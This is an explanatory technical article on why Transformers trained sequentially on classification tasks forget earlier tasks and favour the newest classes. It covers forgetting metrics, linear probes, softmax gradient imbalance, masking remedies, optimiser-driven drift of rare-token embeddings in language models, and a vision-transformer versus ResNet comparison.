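# Why Transformers trained on one task after another forget the earlier tasks and favour the newest

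## Training on one task after another, and how forgetting is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is the rapid and severe loss of what a neural network learned earlier when its training continues on new data alone. Continual learning, the field that studies it, looks for ways to train a network on a changing stream of data without that loss. The Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models and many image classifiers, also suffers from catastrophic forgetting. When it trains on a series of classification tasks with only the newest task's data, its accuracy on the earlier tasks can fall to zero, and it then assigns almost every input to the classes it learned last.

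Researchers observed this forgetting in neural networks nearly thirty years before the Transformer. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one, and then on 17 involving the number two. After a single round of training on the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones properly, even 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets. Roger Ratcliff found the same kind of loss in 1990, in networks that had to recognise items from earlier training. These results contradicted an earlier guess by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that in 1986 they expected forgetting to be mild, because the many small weight changes that serve a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on an old one.

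Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same small network can learn both tasks if training mixes their examples, so weights that solve both tasks exist and the forgetting isn't due to a lack of capacity. Sequential training moves the network away from those weights because each update lowers the loss on the new task, and that loss doesn't measure performance on the old one.

### What a Transformer computes

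Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer for machine translation. It works on a sequence of tokens (in their case words and pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector. The body of the network is a stack of blocks, and each block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. In the attention layer, learned matrices turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much the second contributes to the first, and the new vector is the weighted sum of the values:

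Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of the keys, and the softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. The feed-forward layer, a small two-layer network, then transforms each token's vector separately, using the same weights at every position, so information passes between tokens only through attention. A residual connection around each layer adds the layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation keeps the vectors on a steady scale. Finally, a linear layer and another softmax produce probabilities.

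Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied this design to images with as few changes as they could. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and maps the pixels of each patch linearly to a vector. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 vectors. The model adds a learned position embedding to each vector to mark where its patch was in the image, and puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token collects information from the patches through attention in each block, and its final normalised state serves as a summary of the whole image. In the smallest of the three models Dosovitskiy and colleagues built, this summary is a list of 768 numbers.

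These numbers are the image's features, the vector that the body of the network computes just before the output layer. For a new classification task, Dosovitskiy and colleagues remove the old output layer and attach a fresh linear one with a set of weights for each class. If φ(x) stands for the features of image x, the logit of class k, its score before the softmax, is

z(k) = w(k) · φ(x) + b(k)

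and the probability of class k is exp(z(k)) divided by the sum of exp(z(j)) over all classes j. The model predicts the class with the highest logit. An error on an old image can therefore arise in two places. Training may have changed φ, so that the image now has different features, or it may have changed the weights w and biases b that read those features. Most of what follows about measurement is an attempt to tell these apart.

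### Sequential fine-tuning in three settings

Sequential fine-tuning means training one model on task 1, then on task 2, and so on, using only the current task's data and no method to prevent forgetting of earlier tasks. Joint training, which uses the data from all tasks at once, is the usual upper reference for performance.

How badly sequential fine-tuning fails depends on what the model must decide at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings. In one of its examples, a model first learns about cats and dogs, and later about cows and horses.

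Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a cat after training on both tasks. In task-incremental learning, the photograph is labelled "task 1", so the model only has to choose between cat and dog. It may keep a separate output layer for each task, or even a separate network. With separate networks it forgets nothing, so van de Ven and colleagues think the proper test in this setting is whether sharing one network has any benefit over keeping several.

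In class-incremental learning, the model isn't told which task the photograph comes from, so it must choose among cat, dog, cow and horse. It has to tell a cat from a cow even though no stage of its training included both.

Domain-incremental learning keeps the classes fixed while the kind of input changes. The four animals fit this setting if both tasks use the same question, such as whether police forces work with the animal. The answer is no for cats and cows and yes for dogs and horses. The second task adds examples that look different but have the same two possible answers, and the model does not need to work out which task the cat belongs to. A more natural case is recognising the same objects first indoors and then outdoors.

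If X is the set of inputs, C the set of tasks and Y the set of labels within a task, the model must learn a function from X × C to Y in the task-incremental setting, from X to Y in the domain-incremental setting, and from X to C × Y in the class-incremental setting, where it must also predict the task.

To compare the settings, van de Ven and colleagues split two standard image collections into tasks: the ten handwritten digits of MNIST into five tasks of two, and the hundred classes of small photographs in CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten. Their networks were not Transformers, and for the photographs they froze the first, convolutional layers after pre-training. The final accuracies, averaged over all tasks, were these:

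| Setting | Digits, sequential | Digits, joint | Photographs, sequential | Photographs, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 84.3% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 78.8% |
| Domain-incremental | 60.1% | 98.6% | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Class-incremental | 19.9% | 98.2% | 7.7% | 49.8% |

In the class-incremental result on digits, the average accuracy of 19.9% over five tasks is almost exactly what a model would score if it got 99.5% on the last two digits and 0% on the other eight.

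The three rows differ in training as well as testing. In the task-incremental runs, each task had its own output units and the softmax included only the current task's units, so training on cows and horses would not change the output weights for cat and dog. Chance accuracy also differs. For the digits, it is 50% in the first two rows and 10% in the third, so the 60.1% in the domain-incremental row is only about 10 percentage points above chance.

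### The accuracy matrix

A single final average hides the course of the forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed testing the model on every task after each stage of training and writing the results in a matrix. The entry R(i,j) is the test accuracy on task j after the model has finished training on task i. For three tasks, with invented figures in per cent, the part of the matrix that concerns forgetting might look like this:

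| | Task 1: cats, dogs | Task 2: cows, horses | Task 3: sheep, goats |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 96 | – | – |
| After task 2 | 60 | 94 | – |
| After task 3 | 30 | 52 | 95 |

The diagonal holds each task's accuracy just after the model learned it, and reading down a column shows what became of it. Average accuracy is the mean of the last row. For T tasks,

average accuracy = (R(T,1) + R(T,2) + … + R(T,T)) / T

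which here gives (30 + 52 + 95) / 3 = 59%. Backward transfer compares the last row with the diagonal. It is the mean of R(T,j) − R(j,j) over all tasks except the last, which has had no time to change:

backward transfer = ((30 − 96) + (52 − 94)) / 2 = (−66 − 42) / 2 = −54 points

A negative value is forgetting, and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato reserve the word catastrophic for large negative values. A positive value would mean that later training had improved the earlier tasks. (The cells above the diagonal, left empty here, go into a further measure, forward transfer: how much earlier training helps on a task the model has not yet reached.)

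Neither number is safe on its own. In their 2024 chapter van de Ven and colleagues give the extreme case for average accuracy. A model with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as a rigid model with 100% on the first and 0% on the second, though the first model forgot everything and the second learned nothing new. Backward transfer separates them, but it can flatter a model that never learned much. The two measures fit together by simple algebra:

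average accuracy = mean of the diagonal + ((T − 1) / T) × backward transfer

In the example, 95 + (2/3) × (−54) = 59. The formula also helps in interpreting published results. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a plain network on 20 tasks of handwritten digits, with the digits rotated by a different angle in each task. With one pass over each task's data, average accuracy was 0.53 and backward transfer was −0.08. With five passes, the figures were 0.43 and −0.40. Working back to the diagonal gives a mean accuracy just after learning of about 0.61 with one pass and about 0.81 with five. Measured forgetting was five times greater with five passes partly because the network had learned each task better to begin with.

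Complete forgetting is easy to recognise with these measures. Suppose a model learns each of ten tasks to 95% accuracy, but at the end scores 95% on the tenth and 0% on the other nine. Its average accuracy is 95 / 10 = 9.5%, and its backward transfer is −95 points. In *A Comparative Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation in Sequential Task Adaptation* (Abrahamyan and Kumar, 2026), a Transformer fine-tuned in turn on ten tasks of sorting user requests by intent ended very near this pattern, with an average accuracy of 10%, compared with 87% under joint training.

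An accuracy of zero is worse than guessing, since a model that chose at random among a hundred classes would still be right about 1% of the time. A model that scores zero on nine out of ten tasks must be systematically avoiding the old classes, which researchers call recency bias. The same model would be unlikely to score this low in the task-incremental setting, where it chooses only between the classes of one task, such as cat and dog. Even if it had forgotten everything about both, it would still get about half the photographs right. A backward transfer of −45 points can therefore mean total loss in the task-incremental setting but only partial loss when the model has to choose among all the classes.

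### Linear probes, and shallow and deep forgetting

All of these measures are based on the model's final answers, which can become wrong even when the features remain as informative as before. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a network whose features swap places. In a small version with two features, cats produce (2, 0), dogs produce (0, 2), and the output layer uses the first number as the score for cat and the second as the score for dog. If training on another task swaps the features, cats produce (0, 2) and dogs produce (2, 0). The unchanged output layer then labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat, so accuracy drops from 100% to zero, even though the features for cats and dogs are exactly as far apart as before.

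A linear probe detects this. The experimenter freezes the body of the network, fits a new linear classifier to its features for labelled training images from the old task, and measures the classifier's accuracy on test images. In the miniature case, the probe learns the swapped reading and scores 100%. Davari and colleagues fit one probe before the model trains on a new task and another afterwards, and use the difference in accuracy to measure forgetting in the features.

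The meaning of a probe score depends on which classes the probe has to separate. Davari and colleagues train their probe on the old task alone, so in the animal example it would only have to tell cats from dogs. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-observation*, fit one probe to the data from all tasks together, which would also require features that separate cats from cows. A network could therefore score well on the first probe and poorly on the second.

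Hess and colleagues used their probe to question whether joint training is a good baseline for measuring forgetting. They split image collections at random into four equal chunks, so that the kind of data never changed, and trained on one chunk after another. After each chunk they stored a copy of the network's body, and at the end they fitted a probe to the combined features of all four copies. This combination cannot forget, since it keeps every earlier state, yet it consistently scored below a model that had trained at each stage on all the chunks so far. They suggest that some useful features emerge only when training can directly compare examples from different chunks. The combined copies are not quite equivalent to a single model with perfect memory, but a check found that this difference had only a minor effect. If they are right, part of the performance gap between sequential and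 joint training is not due to forgetting. Backward transfer avoids this problem because it compares a model only with earlier versions of itself.

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, call a loss in the outputs that a linear probe can recover "shallow forgetting", and a loss in the features themselves "deep forgetting". They measure shallow forgetting as the change in the model's own accuracy on task j between the end of stage j and the end of a later stage i, and deep forgetting as the same change in a probe's accuracy. If the model's accuracy on cats and dogs falls from 95% to 0% while the probe's falls from 96% to 88%, shallow forgetting is 95 points and deep forgetting is 8. The old features still support 88% accuracy, but the output layer no longer achieves it. The 95 points are slightly more than the definition of shallow forgetting allows, because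 they include any loss from damage to the features that no probe can repair. This discrepancy hardly matters when the features are nearly intact.

A linear probe can miss information that the features still hold in a form no linear classifier can read, so a low score does not prove that the information has been erased. A high score shows that the knowledge is still in the features, but the model's own predictions remain wrong until someone refits the output layer. Probing also requires labelled examples of the old task, which sequential fine-tuning does not use.

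Lanzillotta and colleagues measured both losses in vision transformers and convolutional networks, with varying amounts of old data mixed into training. The gap between the two losses was wide when all tasks shared one output layer and much narrower when each task had its own.

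## How the output layer comes to favour the newest classes

A network that has learned to classify cats and dogs and then trains only on cows and horses soon labels photographs of cats as cows or horses. Part of this change happens in the output layer and would happen even if the rest of the network stayed the same. Softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, causes this part of the change.

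### The gradient on each logit

For an image x whose true class is y, the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. With K classes in the output layer, this is

L = −log p(y) = −z(y) + log(exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K)))

The derivative of the second term with respect to z(k) is exp(z(k)) divided by the sum, which is just p(k). The first term adds −1 if k is the true class and nothing otherwise. So

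∂L/∂z(k) = p(k) − 1 if k = y, and p(k) if k ≠ y

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit of the true class and lowers each of the others in proportion to its probability. Suppose the input is a cow and the model assigns 40% to cow, 30% to horse, 20% to cat and 10% to dog. The gradients for these logits are −0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They always add up to zero, so the true class's logit rises by the same amount as the other logits fall in total.

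In joint training this does no harm, because photographs of cats push the cat logit back up. The second task has no photographs of cats or dogs, so their logits only go down, while the horse logit goes down on cows and up on horses. *Dealing with Cross-Task Class Discrimination in Online Continual Learning* (2023) calls this gradient imbalance and derives the bias towards new classes from it.

So far this concerns the scores of new images. Old images are affected because all images share the same output weights. Since z(k) = w(k) · φ(x) + b(k), the gradient on w(k) is the error on the logit multiplied by the features φ(x). One step of size η on a new image x therefore adds η(1 − p(y)) φ(x) to the weights of the true class and subtracts η p(k) φ(x) from the weights of every other class. For an old image x′ with unchanged features, and leaving the biases aside, the logits change as follows:

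new class y: + η (1 − p(y)) φ(x) · φ(x′)

old class k: − η p(k) φ(x) · φ(x′)

How much a training step on a new image changes an old image's scores depends on the dot product of the two images' features. If the dot product is zero, the change to the weights doesn't affect the old image's scores. If a cat and a cow share features, such as those for fur or four legs, each step on the cow image raises the cat image's score for "cow" and lowers its score for "cat". Each step also changes the biases, which shifts a class's score by the same amount for every image.

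### A worked example with frozen features

An example with one old class, one new class and three features shows the effect. The old image is a = (1, 1, 0) and the new image is b = (1, 0, 1), so they share the first feature and each has one of its own. The old class starts with weights (0, 2, 0) and the new class with (0, 0, 0), and there are no biases. The model trains only on b, with step size 1.

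Each step adds a multiple of b to the new-class weights and subtracts the same multiple from the old-class weights. If these multiples sum to c so far, the new-class weights are (c, 0, c) and the old-class weights are (−c, 2, −c). The new class then scores 2c on b and the old class scores −2c, so the old class has probability 1/(1 + e^(4c)), and c grows by this probability at the next step. The old class scores 2 − c on a and the new class scores c, so the old class leads by 2 − 2c.

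| Steps on b | c | Lead of the old class on a | Probability of the new class on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 96% |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 98% |
| 13 | 1.01 | −0.03 | 98% |

At step 13 the model starts to assign the old image to the new class, although no feature has changed. It already classified both images correctly after the first step. The next twelve steps only made it more confident about b, and this caused the error on the old image. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so training keeps changing the weights long after the new images are classified correctly. *New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning* (2023) describes the same effect in real training, where the many easy examples of a new class keep enlarging its weights more than the task requires.

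The old class still has its weight of 2 on the second feature, and a linear probe would easily separate a from b, so the forgetting is entirely shallow.

The push weakens as the model grows more confident, because it is proportional to the probability the model still assigns to the old class on new images. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) contrasts this with squared-error loss, where the suppression depends on the raw logits. It suggests that cross-entropy may therefore do less damage to features, provided the classes are well separated and the model is confident about the new ones.

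### Real networks with frozen features

Lesort, George and Rish (2021), in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, isolated the output layer by freezing pre-trained convolutional networks and training only the last layer. They write a class's logit as the length of its weight vector times the length of the feature vector times the cosine of the angle between them, plus the bias. A class with an unusually long weight vector or a large bias can therefore get the highest logit even on images whose features match it poorly. After five tasks of two classes each on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the two newest classes stood out in both weight-vector length and bias.

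Removing the biases made no difference in the experiments, which fits the worked example, where shared features were enough to overturn the prediction of the old class without any bias. Fixing all weight vectors to the same length usually helped when new classes arrived. It doesn't remove the problem entirely, because two classes with similar features can still have weight vectors that point in similar directions.

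A frozen vision transformer has the same weakness. In *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a linear output layer on top of a frozen transformer through five sessions of CIFAR-100, with a single pass over the data. Half of the classes appeared in only one session, and some examples of the others were scattered across sessions. The final accuracy was 23.1%, compared with 10.4% when the whole transformer was fine-tuned. Freezing the body helped, but the output layer still lost a lot of accuracy by itself. Their proposed method reached 81.0% on the same frozen body. It adds a few trainable vectors, called prompts, to the input and changes how the output layer learns.

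A small store of old examples doesn't restore the balance. In *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on fixed features of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, split into tasks. With stored examples amounting to 0.3% of the data, it reached about 30% accuracy, against 77.6% for joint training on all the tasks. *Bypassing Logits Bias in Online Class-Incremental Learning with a Generative Framework* (2022) explains that the imbalance persists because the new classes still supply far more examples than the old ones, so the upward and downward pushes on an old logit remain unequal.

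Correcting the output layer alone recovers some accuracy, which suggests that this layer is at least partly at fault. After training, *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (2019) multiplies the logits of all new classes by one number and adds another, both fitted on a small set of old and new images. In *STABLE*, Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026) found that several methods for vision transformers scored higher when they classified images by comparing them with stored class averages instead of using a linear output layer.

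### Leaving absent classes out of the softmax

Another remedy acts during training. Masking restricts the softmax to the classes present in the current batch, or in the current task:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / (sum of exp(z(j)) over the classes j that are present)

With the mask, an absent class no longer appears in the loss, so its gradient is zero and training doesn't push its logit down. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) lists this among the standard remedies as the "labels trick". *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) points out that the mask must be removed at test time, because nobody knows which classes the test images belong to. All classes then compete, including those that never competed with each other in training.

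The weakness of masking is that training on cows and horses teaches the model to score cow above horse for a cow, but not whether to score either above cat. Adding 10 to the logits of both cow and horse leaves the masked loss unchanged. The worked example is an extreme case. With the old class masked out, only the new class is left, so its probability is always 1 and its gradient is always zero. The old class keeps its lead of 2 on the old image, but the model never learns the new image, and the two classes stay tied on it at zero. Kang and colleagues found that a mask based on the current batch fails when each batch holds a single image, as expected from this arithmetic.

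A milder version keeps the old classes in the softmax but freezes their weights. The new class must then score higher than the old class on b, so the model does learn b. But the new class's weights on the shared feature still grow, which raises its score on a. In the worked example, freezing delays the step at which the model starts to classify the old image as the new class from 13 to 28, but doesn't prevent it.

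*SS-IL* (2020) trains with stored examples and uses two softmaxes, one over the old classes for old images and one over the new classes for new images. The old images now train the model to tell the old classes apart, and the new images no longer lower the old classes' scores. But again, no term in this loss compares an old class with a new one.

Masking works better in practice when the data provide that comparison in some other way. In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, masking alone reduced forgetting on CIFAR-100 from 35.1 to 11.7 points. Their stream brought some old classes back, so a batch could contain both old and new classes. They also credit the frozen body for the improvement. If the features change too, protecting the old weights helps less, because those weights were trained on the earlier features.

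Masking can also reduce accuracy. Lesort and colleagues tested a strict form that updates only the weights of the true class, and it helped when each task brought new classes. But when they shuffled all the data together, on a collection of 50 filmed objects, the ordinary linear layer reached 76.3% accuracy and the masked one 27.3%, with very large differences between runs. A classifier learns to tell similar classes apart by lowering the scores of the wrong classes, which causes problems only when it always lowers the scores of the same classes.

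### When old classes come back

Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2025), in *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection*, studied a setting in which old classes return naturally. They trained a convolutional network on half of the training images for 50 CIFAR-100 classes, and then on 99 tasks of up to 2,000 images. Each of the 100 classes had a 15% chance of appearing in any task. They compared plain fine-tuning with two regularisation methods, EWC and MAS, which penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

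When the loss updated the output weights of all classes, accuracy collapsed for plain fine-tuning, EWC and MAS. Even with the EWC and MAS penalties, the networks did worse on classes they had last been trained on longer ago. Freezing the output weights of classes absent from the current task removed much of this bias. Final accuracy was then 42.3% for plain fine-tuning, 54.4% for EWC and 55.6% for MAS. Averaged over the whole sequence, MAS reached 49.3%, compared with 69.8% for joint training.

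Repeating the classes accounts for part of this success. If classes appear independently, two given classes have a 2.25% chance of being in the same task, and over 99 tasks about 90% of pairs share a task at least once. Most old classes are therefore compared with most new ones, which doesn't happen with masking in the ordinary setting. In the same study, plain fine-tuning on a sequence without repetition, 50 classes followed by ten tasks of five, ended at 5.1%, about what a model would score if it got the five newest classes right and the other 95 wrong.

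### Language models and rare tokens

A language model's output layer scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. Each token has its own weight vector, called its output embedding, so the vocabulary is in effect a long list of classes. If a model trained mostly on English is then trained on Korean text, many English tokens almost never occur as the correct answer, so the gradient on their weights has the same form as the gradient on the weights for cat and dog during the second task.

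One might expect this to matter little, because the model gives most absent tokens a tiny probability and the push on them is correspondingly tiny. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, argue that the optimiser makes it matter. Language models usually train with a version of Adam, which changes each weight by

−η m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. If a gradient is tiny but always has the same sign, m and √v shrink together and their ratio stays near 1. The weight then moves by almost the full learning rate at every step. Gradients that change sign cancel out in m and produce smaller moves. The output embeddings of absent tokens receive just the kind of small, steady push that Adam enlarges most.

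To find out how much forgetting this causes, Han and colleagues trained six models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 40 million tokens of Korean, with no old data. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on English text and code. In each run they froze one group of weights at its original values and checked how much of the forgetting disappeared. They grouped the weights by location (input embeddings, output embeddings or the body of the network) and by the size of √v.

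In five of the six models, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest √v removed between 31% and 51% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean at least as well as before. Freezing weights with equally small √v in the input embeddings or the body had almost no effect. Because the output group was much larger than the body group, Han and colleagues also froze an equal number of body weights, which removed between 0.4% and 12.3% of the forgetting. The sixth and smallest model broke down at its best learning rate but showed the same pattern at a lower one.

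Stopping the drift of rare tokens' output embeddings left at least half of the catastrophic forgetting in four of the five models, and nearly half in the other, so the paper's subtitle overstates their role when it says that forgetting "lives in" them. Freezing body weights with larger √v removed between 26% and 57% of the forgetting, sometimes more than stopping the embeddings' drift did, but it usually impaired the learning of Korean substantially. Stopping the drift of the rare tokens' embeddings barely affects learning, because the new data provide little useful training for them.

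This suggests raising ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer only. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the typical output weight has a √v of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, so its step shrinks to less than a thousandth of its former size. Tokens common in the new text have much larger gradients, so the model can still learn them. Across seven models of up to 12 billion parameters, this change removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting. The benefit was less reliable in one model with 410 million parameters, where six repeated runs gave reductions from 5% to 47%, and the model also learned less Korean in the runs with the smallest reductions.

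Forgetting increased with the share of old text made up of tokens that were rare in the new data. For the same 410-million-parameter model, this share was 34% when the new data were mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. Loss on old text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 nats per token respectively (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The increase for Korean was partly due to a higher learning rate, which the researchers estimate made forgetting about four times as large. A quarter of 0.66 is still about twice the increase for code. The share can be used to rank new datasets for a given model, but not to predict how much a different model will forget.

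When the new data use familiar vocabulary, the output embeddings contribute much less to forgetting. On a set of English instructions, freezing them removed under 3% of the forgetting in two models, and 12% in a third that uses the same weights for its input and output embeddings. Freezing the feed-forward layers removed between 28% and 45%, but also reduced learning somewhat. Attention may matter too, since freezing the attention layers removed 43% of the forgetting in one model on Korean instructions. Han and colleagues leave open how much of that was independent of the output layer.

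Repairing the output embeddings after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting and made the models worse at Korean. The absent tokens had drifted mostly in one common direction, which the repair subtracted. Han and colleagues found that the remaining changes to the same embeddings partly compensated for the drift, so removing only the drift upsets that adjustment. The two-number correction for image classifiers is gentler because it shifts all new classes together and keeps their order as long as the scale factor is positive.

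Han and colleagues tested only language models, and their explanation requires an optimiser that, like Adam, rescales the step for each weight separately. Vision transformers often train with Adam too, so they may come to favour new classes over old ones faster than the worked example, which uses plain gradient descent, suggests.

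## Evidence that vision transformers favour new classes

The gradient that lowers the scores of absent classes comes from the loss, so it acts on any network with a softmax output layer. A vision transformer could still be more biased towards new classes than other networks, for example if it needs longer training or a different training recipe. To test this, researchers have to measure the bias separately from accuracy, because a model can lose accuracy on old classes without favouring new ones.

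### Measuring recency bias

Most measures start from a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. With many classes it is easier to read when grouped by task. *TriRE* (2023) counts the task as correct if the model picks any class from the image's own task, so a cat labelled as a dog still counts as task 1. An invented matrix for the three animal tasks used earlier, with 100 test images per task, might look like this:

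| True task | Predicted task 1 | Predicted task 2 | Predicted task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1: cats, dogs | 32 | 14 | 54 |
| Task 2: cows, horses | 3 | 55 | 42 |
| Task 3: sheep, goats | 1 | 2 | 97 |

Accuracy on the three tasks is still 30%, 52% and 95%, so the model put seven images on the diagonal in the right task but the wrong class. It put 110 images in a later task than their own and only 6 in an earlier one.

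The simplest measure is the share of old-class images that the model assigns to the newest classes, here (54 + 42) / 200 = 48%. Bhat, Niesten and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning Beyond Experience Rehearsal and Full Model Surrogates*, instead measure the share of all predictions on a balanced test set that falls on each task. In the example, these shares are 12%, 24% and 64%, whereas an unbiased model would give each task about a third. An even spread doesn't guarantee accuracy, since random guessing also produces one.

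These matrices often show a strong bias even when training includes some protection against forgetting. *TriRE* reports that models trained with two common replay methods on five tasks of CIFAR-100, with 200 stored images, often put most test images in the newest task. In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026), a model learned the MNIST digits two at a time with a penalty on changing important weights. It ended with almost zero accuracy on the first four pairs and labelled most of their images as one of the last two digits.

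Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DRDN*, examined DyTox, a vision transformer that adds a learned token for each task. They trained a six-layer model from scratch on ten tasks of CIFAR-100, with 2,000 stored images, and found that 90.4% of its errors crossed from one task to another. They take this as evidence of confusion between tasks, but errors spread evenly over the 99 wrong classes for any image would cross tasks 90.9% of the time, because 90 of those classes belong to other tasks. The figure also doesn't show whether the errors went to newer or older tasks.

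The paper's own method lowered the share to 78.3% and the total number of errors from 3,952 to 3,460. Errors within a task rose from about 380 to about 750, so the share fell partly because the model more often confused classes learned together.

The least biased method also doesn't always have the highest accuracy. The survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) compared several replay methods on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters instead of using attention. Fine-tuning with stored images reached 40.9% accuracy and had a clear recency bias. iCaRL, which assigns each image to the class with the nearest average features, removed most of the bias and reached 43.5%. Another method, LUCIR, reached 47.3% although some of the bias remained.

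All these measures use only the model's top prediction. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) proposes finer ones, including the true class's rank among the predictions and a "confusion margin", which is 1 plus the probability of the true class minus the highest probability. If the model gives a cat image 40% for cat and 45% for cow, the margin is 0.95. If it gives 1% for cat and 90% for cow, the margin is 0.11. Accuracy treats both as the same error, though the old class is much further behind in the second case. The margin stays at 1 as long as the true class has the highest probability, so it can't give early warning of errors. The true class's probability can fall earlier, as in the worked example above, where it dropped from 88% to about 50% on the old image before the first error.

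### ViT-tiny and ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Vision Transformers for Incremental Learning*, directly compared the bias of a vision transformer with that of a convolutional network. They started from LUCIR, which was designed for convolutional networks, and replaced its ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network with 12 million parameters, with ViT-tiny, a small vision transformer with 5 million. Both networks started from random weights.

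Each model learned 100 ImageNet classes, first 50 and then ten more at each of five steps. At each step it trained on all the images of the new classes and 20 stored images of each old class. The loss also penalised changes to the features. These conditions are much milder than sequential fine-tuning, so any bias in these models persisted despite the stored images and the penalty.

After the first step, with 50 old classes and 10 new ones, ViT-tiny assigned 20.5% of old-class test images to new classes, and ResNet-18 assigned 11.2%. Both figures indicate a bias towards new classes. An old image has 59 possible wrong classes, 10 of them new, so evenly spread errors would send about 17% of misclassified old images to new classes. With errors spread this way, ViT-tiny couldn't reach 20.5% even if it misclassified every old image. ResNet-18 would have to misclassify two thirds of old images to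 reach 11.2%, but its accuracy averaged about 70% over the whole sequence.

The output layer in this experiment differs from the ordinary one. It computes each logit as

z(k) = η × cosine of the angle between w(k) and φ(x)

where η is a learned multiplier shared by all classes. A class can't gain from a long weight vector or a large bias term, because the formula contains neither. The preference for new classes must therefore come from the directions of the weight vectors and features, which fits the earlier finding that equal weight lengths help but don't cure the problem.

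Yu and colleagues blame a conflict between LUCIR's margin ranking loss and Mixup and CutMix, two augmentation methods that vision transformers depend on heavily when trained on little data. The loss pushes the score of a stored image's true class above the scores of competing new classes by a set margin, so each image needs one definite label. Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. An image that is 60% cat and 40% cow has no single true class, so ViT-tiny had to train without the margin loss, while ResNet-18 kept it.

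This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. A direct test would measure the bias of ResNet-18 without the margin loss. Their closest experiment gave ResNet-18 the transformer's augmentation and replaced its margin loss with balanced fine-tuning, the correction they used for the transformer. Average accuracy fell from 70.5% to 69.3% in this setting, and by up to 7 points in others. They didn't report the bias for these runs, and balanced fine-tuning would have hidden some of it anyway.

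Balanced fine-tuning adds a second stage to each step. The model first trains on more than a thousand images per new class and 20 per old class. Then the researchers freeze its body and train only the output layer on a small, balanced set of stored images from old and new classes. This balance brings the upward and downward pushes on an old class's logit much closer to equal. After this stage, the confusion matrix shows a much weaker preference for new classes. Since the features didn't change during the second stage, much of the bias must have been in the output layer.

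### What the gap says about attention

The two networks differed in much more than attention. ResNet-18 usually trains for 90 epochs (passes over the data), while ViT-tiny trained for 400 or 800 on the first 50 classes and needed more than 2,000 to reach its best accuracy. Yu and colleagues expected long training to increase the bias, so they shortened the later steps to 50 epochs.

The output layer's learned multiplier η also differed. It was 34 for ResNet-18 but only 10 for ViT-tiny, because a learning rate that suited the transformer's body was too low for its output layer. Suppose the true class has a cosine 0.5 higher than each of 99 other classes. Its probability is almost 100% with η = 34, but only about 60% with η = 10. The other 40% or so is spread over the wrong classes, and training keeps pushing their logits down in proportion to their probabilities. This alone could add to the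 bias, although Yu and colleagues studied the low multiplier only as a cause of low accuracy.

Changes to training reversed the accuracy gap. At first, ViT-tiny's accuracy averaged 60.0% over the sequence, against 70.5% for ResNet-18. Doubling its training on the first 50 classes to 800 epochs raised its average to 67.1%. With balanced fine-tuning and a higher learning rate for the output layer, it beat ResNet-18 by 3.7 points. The final version, which replaced the patch-cutting step and the first transformer block with four convolutional layers, reached 79.4%. Its average forgetting was 2.4 points, against 13.9 for ResNet-18.

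None of these runs changed only the attention layers, so the original 9.3-point gap in bias can't be attributed to attention. The gap fits a broader warning in *Meta-Attention for ViT-Backed Continual Learning* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) that methods built for convolutional networks can lose much of their performance when applied unchanged to vision transformers.

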